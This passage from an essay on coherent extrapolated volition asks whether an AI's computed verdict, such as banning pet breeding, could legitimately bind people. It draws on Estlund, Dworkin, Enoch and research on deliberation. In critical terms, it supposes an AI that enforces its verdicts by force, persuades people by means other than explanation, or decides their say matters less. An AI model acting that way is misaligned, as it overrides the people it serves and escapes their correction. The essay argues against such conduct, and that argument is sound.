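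The dilemma gets worse as the verdict gets harder to explain, a difficulty Yudkowsky calls distance. If most dog owners would agree after an afternoon of hearing the arguments, nobody would need to force them. If persuading them would take thirty years, that would be slow, though Swiss women waited much longer for the vote. If no living person could follow the reasons, the AI could win people over only by means other than explaining them. An AI skilled enough to do that could probably talk people into anything, so their agreement would be poor evidence that the verdict was right.

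### Votes, vetoes and trial periods

If people approved the ban on breeding pets in a referendum, it would bind dissenters like any other law. But its authority would come from the vote, and the computation would only have given people a reason to vote for it. If nine in ten voted against the ban, it would fail, however accurate the procedure was.

People could instead vote beforehand to accept whatever the procedure concluded. Those who voted yes would actually have consented, but they would be deferring blindly, which Lafont objects to. The result would also bind those who voted no and children too young to vote.

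A veto, such as the one CEV's last judge would have, can stop a verdict but can't show that people accept the verdicts it lets through. Suppose the ban takes effect unless half of all adults vote against it. If 60 per cent of adults vote, five voters in six would have to oppose the ban to stop it (50 ÷ 60 ≈ 83 per cent).

Gradual adoption is more promising. One town might volunteer to stop breeding pets for twenty years while others watched to see whether its residents became lonelier. This would give people evidence that didn't depend on trusting the AI, much as the first Swiss cantons to let women vote gave evidence to the rest. The town would still have to overrule its own dissenters, although they could leave a town more easily than a country. Some verdicts can't be tried locally, such as a verdict on whether anyone should send self-copying machines to other stars.

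### Being right and being in charge

Even if the procedure's verdicts are correct, people may not be obliged to obey them. In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan about giving economists power over voters' decisions, Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer that people who are right should therefore be obeyed. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. If being right were enough, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule a country by finding out whether Catholicism was true, and if the Catholics were powerful enough, they would only have to convince themselves.

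Estlund thinks expertise justifies authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to expertise. Reasonable views can be mistaken, but not crazy or vicious. Researchers who compare educated voters with others can control for race, class, gender and religion, yet a citizen may reasonably suspect that some other trait of educated people distorts their judgement. People could reasonably have the same suspicion about an AI and its training data, even if the AI were accurate. A long record of success might eventually make the suspicion unreasonable, but people have no agreed way to measure success on questions of value.

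*Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, gives another reason why expertise may not justify authority. Different procedures can make different options available, so a procedure that chooses less well may still lead to a better outcome if its options are better. An AI that imposed a ban on breeding pets might need inspectors in every street. A town that had agreed on a milder rule might rely on neighbours to follow it, an option that may not exist for anyone who imposes a rule from outside.

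### What people would have agreed to

Supporters of computed reflection can say that the verdict comes from the people themselves, because they would agree with it if they thought better. Dworkin made the classic objection to this kind of argument in *The Original Position*, a 1973 essay on Rawls. Rawls had defended his principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

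In one of Dworkin's examples, two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because she is about to win. She would certainly have agreed to abandon it if someone had raised the possibility before the game. For Dworkin, her hypothetical agreement only shows that abandoning the hand is fair, and that fairness is the real argument for doing so. In another example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

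The painting example is a weaker objection to CEV than it looks, because the man would have agreed out of ignorance, whereas CEV is based on what people would want if they knew more. The poker example is harder to answer. If a better-informed dog owner would accept the ban, she would have reasons for accepting it, and the AI could give her those reasons now, which leads back to arguing in public.

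Hypothetical consent sometimes seems to matter. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares unconscious patients who need a blood transfusion. One would have refused because he is afraid of needles, a fear he would like to lose. Another would have refused because she is a Christian Scientist, a member of a church that relies on prayer for healing. Enoch thinks a doctor may treat the man but has a serious reason not to treat the woman, because treating her would go against a faith that is central to who she is. He uses the term "non-alienation" for the concern to avoid acting against such commitments, and he thinks hypothetical consent can satisfy it.

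CEV meets this standard fairly well. It would disregard Fred's wish to kill Steve because Fred himself hopes to be free of hatred, much as Enoch's patient would like to be free of his fear.

But autonomy also involves what Enoch calls sovereignty, or having the last say. His daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. If he insists and she still refuses, she takes over a decision that belongs to him, even though she doesn't threaten any deep commitment of his, and even if he might decide differently under other conditions. Enoch thinks political authority depends heavily on sovereignty. A dictatorship whose policies matched everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship, so he considers hypothetical consent hopeless as a basis for political authority.

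This also explains why hypothetical consent works best in emergency medicine. An unconscious patient can't make a decision, so the doctor isn't overruling one. Dworkin allows the same exception for a man found bleeding and unconscious. If the man would have said yes, he loses nothing by not being asked. Most people, however, can be asked, so this exception doesn't cover them.

Another of Enoch's examples is closer to the case of an AI. A man is about to step onto an unstable bridge, and the only person who knows of the danger doesn't speak his language. It seems permissible to hold him back until an interpreter arrives. An AI might similarly be justified in stopping people from doing something irreversible while it explained the danger. But this would not justify deciding for them what to do afterwards, and the case for holding them back gets much weaker if the explanation will take thirty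 years.

### The reply that CEV claims no authority

Supporters of CEV can reply that Yudkowsky presented it as the objective of an AI, not as a theory of who may rule. The Arbital article calls it a "thing-to-do" with an extremely advanced AI, for people who are extremely confident that they can align it. Anyone who builds such an AI has to decide what it should do. They can add that a billionaire who gives away a fortune also needs some idea of what is good for people, and few people would say the gifts require a public vote.

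The comparison is fair as long as the AI only offers people things, but stopping someone from breeding dogs uses force. Estlund's test applies to enforcing decisions as well as to claiming authority, so an AI that stopped the breeders would need a justification even if it never told them they had a duty to obey.

CEV's supporters have a better reply. People's extrapolated wishes would include wishes about who decides. Enoch similarly argues that an ideal adviser who knew everything about a person would still want others to respect that person's actual refusal of sex. An accurate extrapolation might likewise show that people care more about having a say over their pets than about getting the answer right. The AI would then make its case and wait. But until the AI had finished the extrapolation, nobody would know whether it would reach that conclusion, and people would have to trust it not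 to decide that their say mattered less than they thought.

### Whose reasons a simulation would find

If Owen and Smith are right that some new reasons depend on people deliberating together, a computed procedure would have to simulate the conversation, and a perfect simulation would contain those reasons. For example, a simulation of the women who met in Ithaca in 1975 would include the moment when someone suggested the term "sexual harassment", and anyone who read the transcript could start using it. Most people learned the term from others anyway. A reason becomes someone's own when they understand, test and accept it, wherever it came from.

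But a simulation that started slightly differently might produce other reasons. If a hundred simulated groups settled on thirty different names for the experience, each name might suggest a slightly different law. The real women had one conversation, and its result was theirs because they took part in it. With a hundred simulated conversations, somebody would have to choose which result to present as ours.

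A simulation also leaves out what a conversation does to the people in it. Lazar and Manuali think it is valuable in itself to engage with someone who disagrees, see the question from their side and change one's mind as a result. A dog owner who had spent a year arguing with a neighbour about pets might accept losing the vote because she knew her neighbour had listened. If software had argued on behalf of both of them, she could still read all the arguments but would have no evidence that anyone had listened to her.

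### Language models outside formal decisions

Lazar and Manuali also give a practical reason for keeping language models out of formal decisions. People with conflicting interests can live together only if those who lose a decision accept it, and they are more likely to accept it if the procedure is fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. A majority vote with protection for minorities and basic rights meets this standard, but Lazar and Manuali doubt that a language model ever could.

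One example is "Generative Social Choice", a project in which Sara Fish and colleagues used a model to write statements representing people's views. In a test on abortion policy, 84 per cent of participants said their assigned statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally. The other 16 per cent could not inspect the model's method to see where it had gone wrong, and another run might have given a different result. If the stakes were higher, people would also have a motive to manipulate the model with carefully worded inputs.

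Few voters could explain exactly how their country turns votes into seats, so transparency can't require everyone to follow the calculation. But a losing party can send its own experts to recount the ballots. If developers published a model with fixed settings, those experts could rerun it and confirm that nobody had tampered with the result. They still couldn't show a losing voter why the result was fair, and a more capable model wouldn't necessarily make this easier.

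Lazar and Manuali are more hopeful about the informal public sphere, where models could reorder social media feeds to discourage extremism, put official information into plain language, or answer conspiracy theories with arguments suited to the person who believes them. A model that did these jobs badly could mislead people, but it would not make the decision for them. On this view, an AI could publish its case against breeding pets, but no parliament should adopt the verdict just because the AI had reached it.

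### Losing the ability to deliberate

Relying on simulated publics could also make real ones worse at deliberating. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper for the institute DemocracyNext, that the abilities people need for deliberation, such as questioning evidence, listening and tolerating conflict, weaken without use. People who train with an abacus can still do arithmetic without it, whereas other tools leave their users less able without them. A simulated public belongs with those other tools, because it "learns nothing, listens to no one" and makes no citizen more capable.

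The paper's argument allows for some automation. Software that transcribes or translates a discussion takes no deliberative work away from the participants. Software that writes a first draft of a summary takes away some, which may be worth it if the participants then revise the draft themselves. But participants deliberate by making sense of their disagreement, so software that does this for them takes over the deliberation itself.

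Chwalisz and colleagues admit that research on how AI affects critical thinking is at an early stage, and they mostly infer a tool's effects from how it works. Assemblies train very few people. They count over 1,000 assemblies worldwide, and if each had a hundred members, about one person in 80,000 would have taken part. Replacing every assembly with a simulation would therefore do little direct harm to the public's abilities. The loss would be much greater if people also stopped arguing at home and at work because they expected a machine to settle the question. After a generation of that, they might agree to a computed verdict without being able to judge its reasons, so their agreement would give it little legitimacy.

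### Whom an enacted system binds and leaves out

Democracies also force people to obey. In a 2006 exchange in Cato Unbound, Caplan points out in *The Bossy Majority* that a panel of economists that blocks a tariff stops the majority from bossing consumers around. Estlund agrees in *On Bosses* that majorities boss people too, and says that his question about what makes someone boss can sometimes be answered satisfactorily. Caplan replies in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" sounds more satisfactory than "because there are more of us", and he suspects that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is justified. Mulligan's *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* (2015) goes further, arguing that objections like Estlund's to rule by the knowledgeable would also exclude democracy and every other plausible arrangement.

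A third of Irish voters opposed repealing the Eighth Amendment, and the new law applies to them too. A supporter of the result can tell them that their votes counted equally, that they heard the arguments and could respond, and that they may campaign to reverse it. This is not consent, but it gives each of them a share in the decision. CEV would give them equal weight in a calculation without asking them to decide anything, though this difference matters less to a minority that loses every vote.

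National laws often affect people who have no vote on them. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, but American laws on AI and carbon emissions affect nearly everyone else. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would count every living human, which no national system does, but animals and future people would still depend on living humans to care about them.

Foreigners can speak for themselves, so a computed estimate of their wishes is a poor substitute for asking them. A pig can't answer, and neither can someone who will be born in 2300. They are more like Enoch's unconscious patient, because nobody can get their actual consent and an estimate of their interests may be the best anyone can offer. The case for considering computed reflection may therefore be strongest when it represents those who cannot speak, although nobody could check the estimate by asking them.

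### Computed reflection as one voice

These arguments suggest using computed reflection as one part of a deliberative system, rather than as a replacement for it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives some support for this by treating alignment as a continuing problem of governance. It asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this. Institutions have to keep answering these questions, and the communities affected need ways to contest the answers.

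For the question of pets, the arrangement might work like this:

1. A university, a government agency and an animal charity each commission a computed reflection, using models that tend to make different mistakes.
2. Each publishes its verdict, its reasons and how often the answer changed when it reran the procedure.
3. A citizens' assembly questions all three, along with breeders, vets and pet owners.
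4. Parliament replies in public within a year and may reject every recommendation.

The AIs would have no vote. Goldstein and Salib point out that AIs are cheap to copy, so giving each one a vote would let them outvote humans, or let whoever could afford the most computing power buy an election. They suggest excluding AIs that act for particular people, since those AIs' votes would only duplicate the people's own. If AIs had preferences of their own, the law could limit their combined share of the vote.

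Persuasion may be slow under this arrangement. If the verdict on pets is right, breeders will keep doing wrong as long as people remain unconvinced, and animals will be harmed because the public is free to disagree.

The opposite danger is that people stop disagreeing. If computed verdicts had turned out well on twenty earlier questions, members of parliament might not dare to reject the next one, and the advice would become binding in practice. Requiring them to explain their decisions would help less if they all asked similar models to write the explanations.

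Money could distort the system too. Suppose each run of a procedure has a 5 per cent chance of favouring the breeders. A trade association that paid for fifty independent runs would have about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting at least one favourable verdict, and it could publish that one and hide the rest. Parliament could require everyone to register each run before starting it, as medical researchers register their trials.

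The arrangement also does not settle what a powerful AI should do while the debate continues. If a breeder asks it for help, it must either help or refuse. Its developers could tell it to obey current law and avoid irreversible steps, but that is also a decision about values, and people could revise it only if they could still change the AI's instructions.
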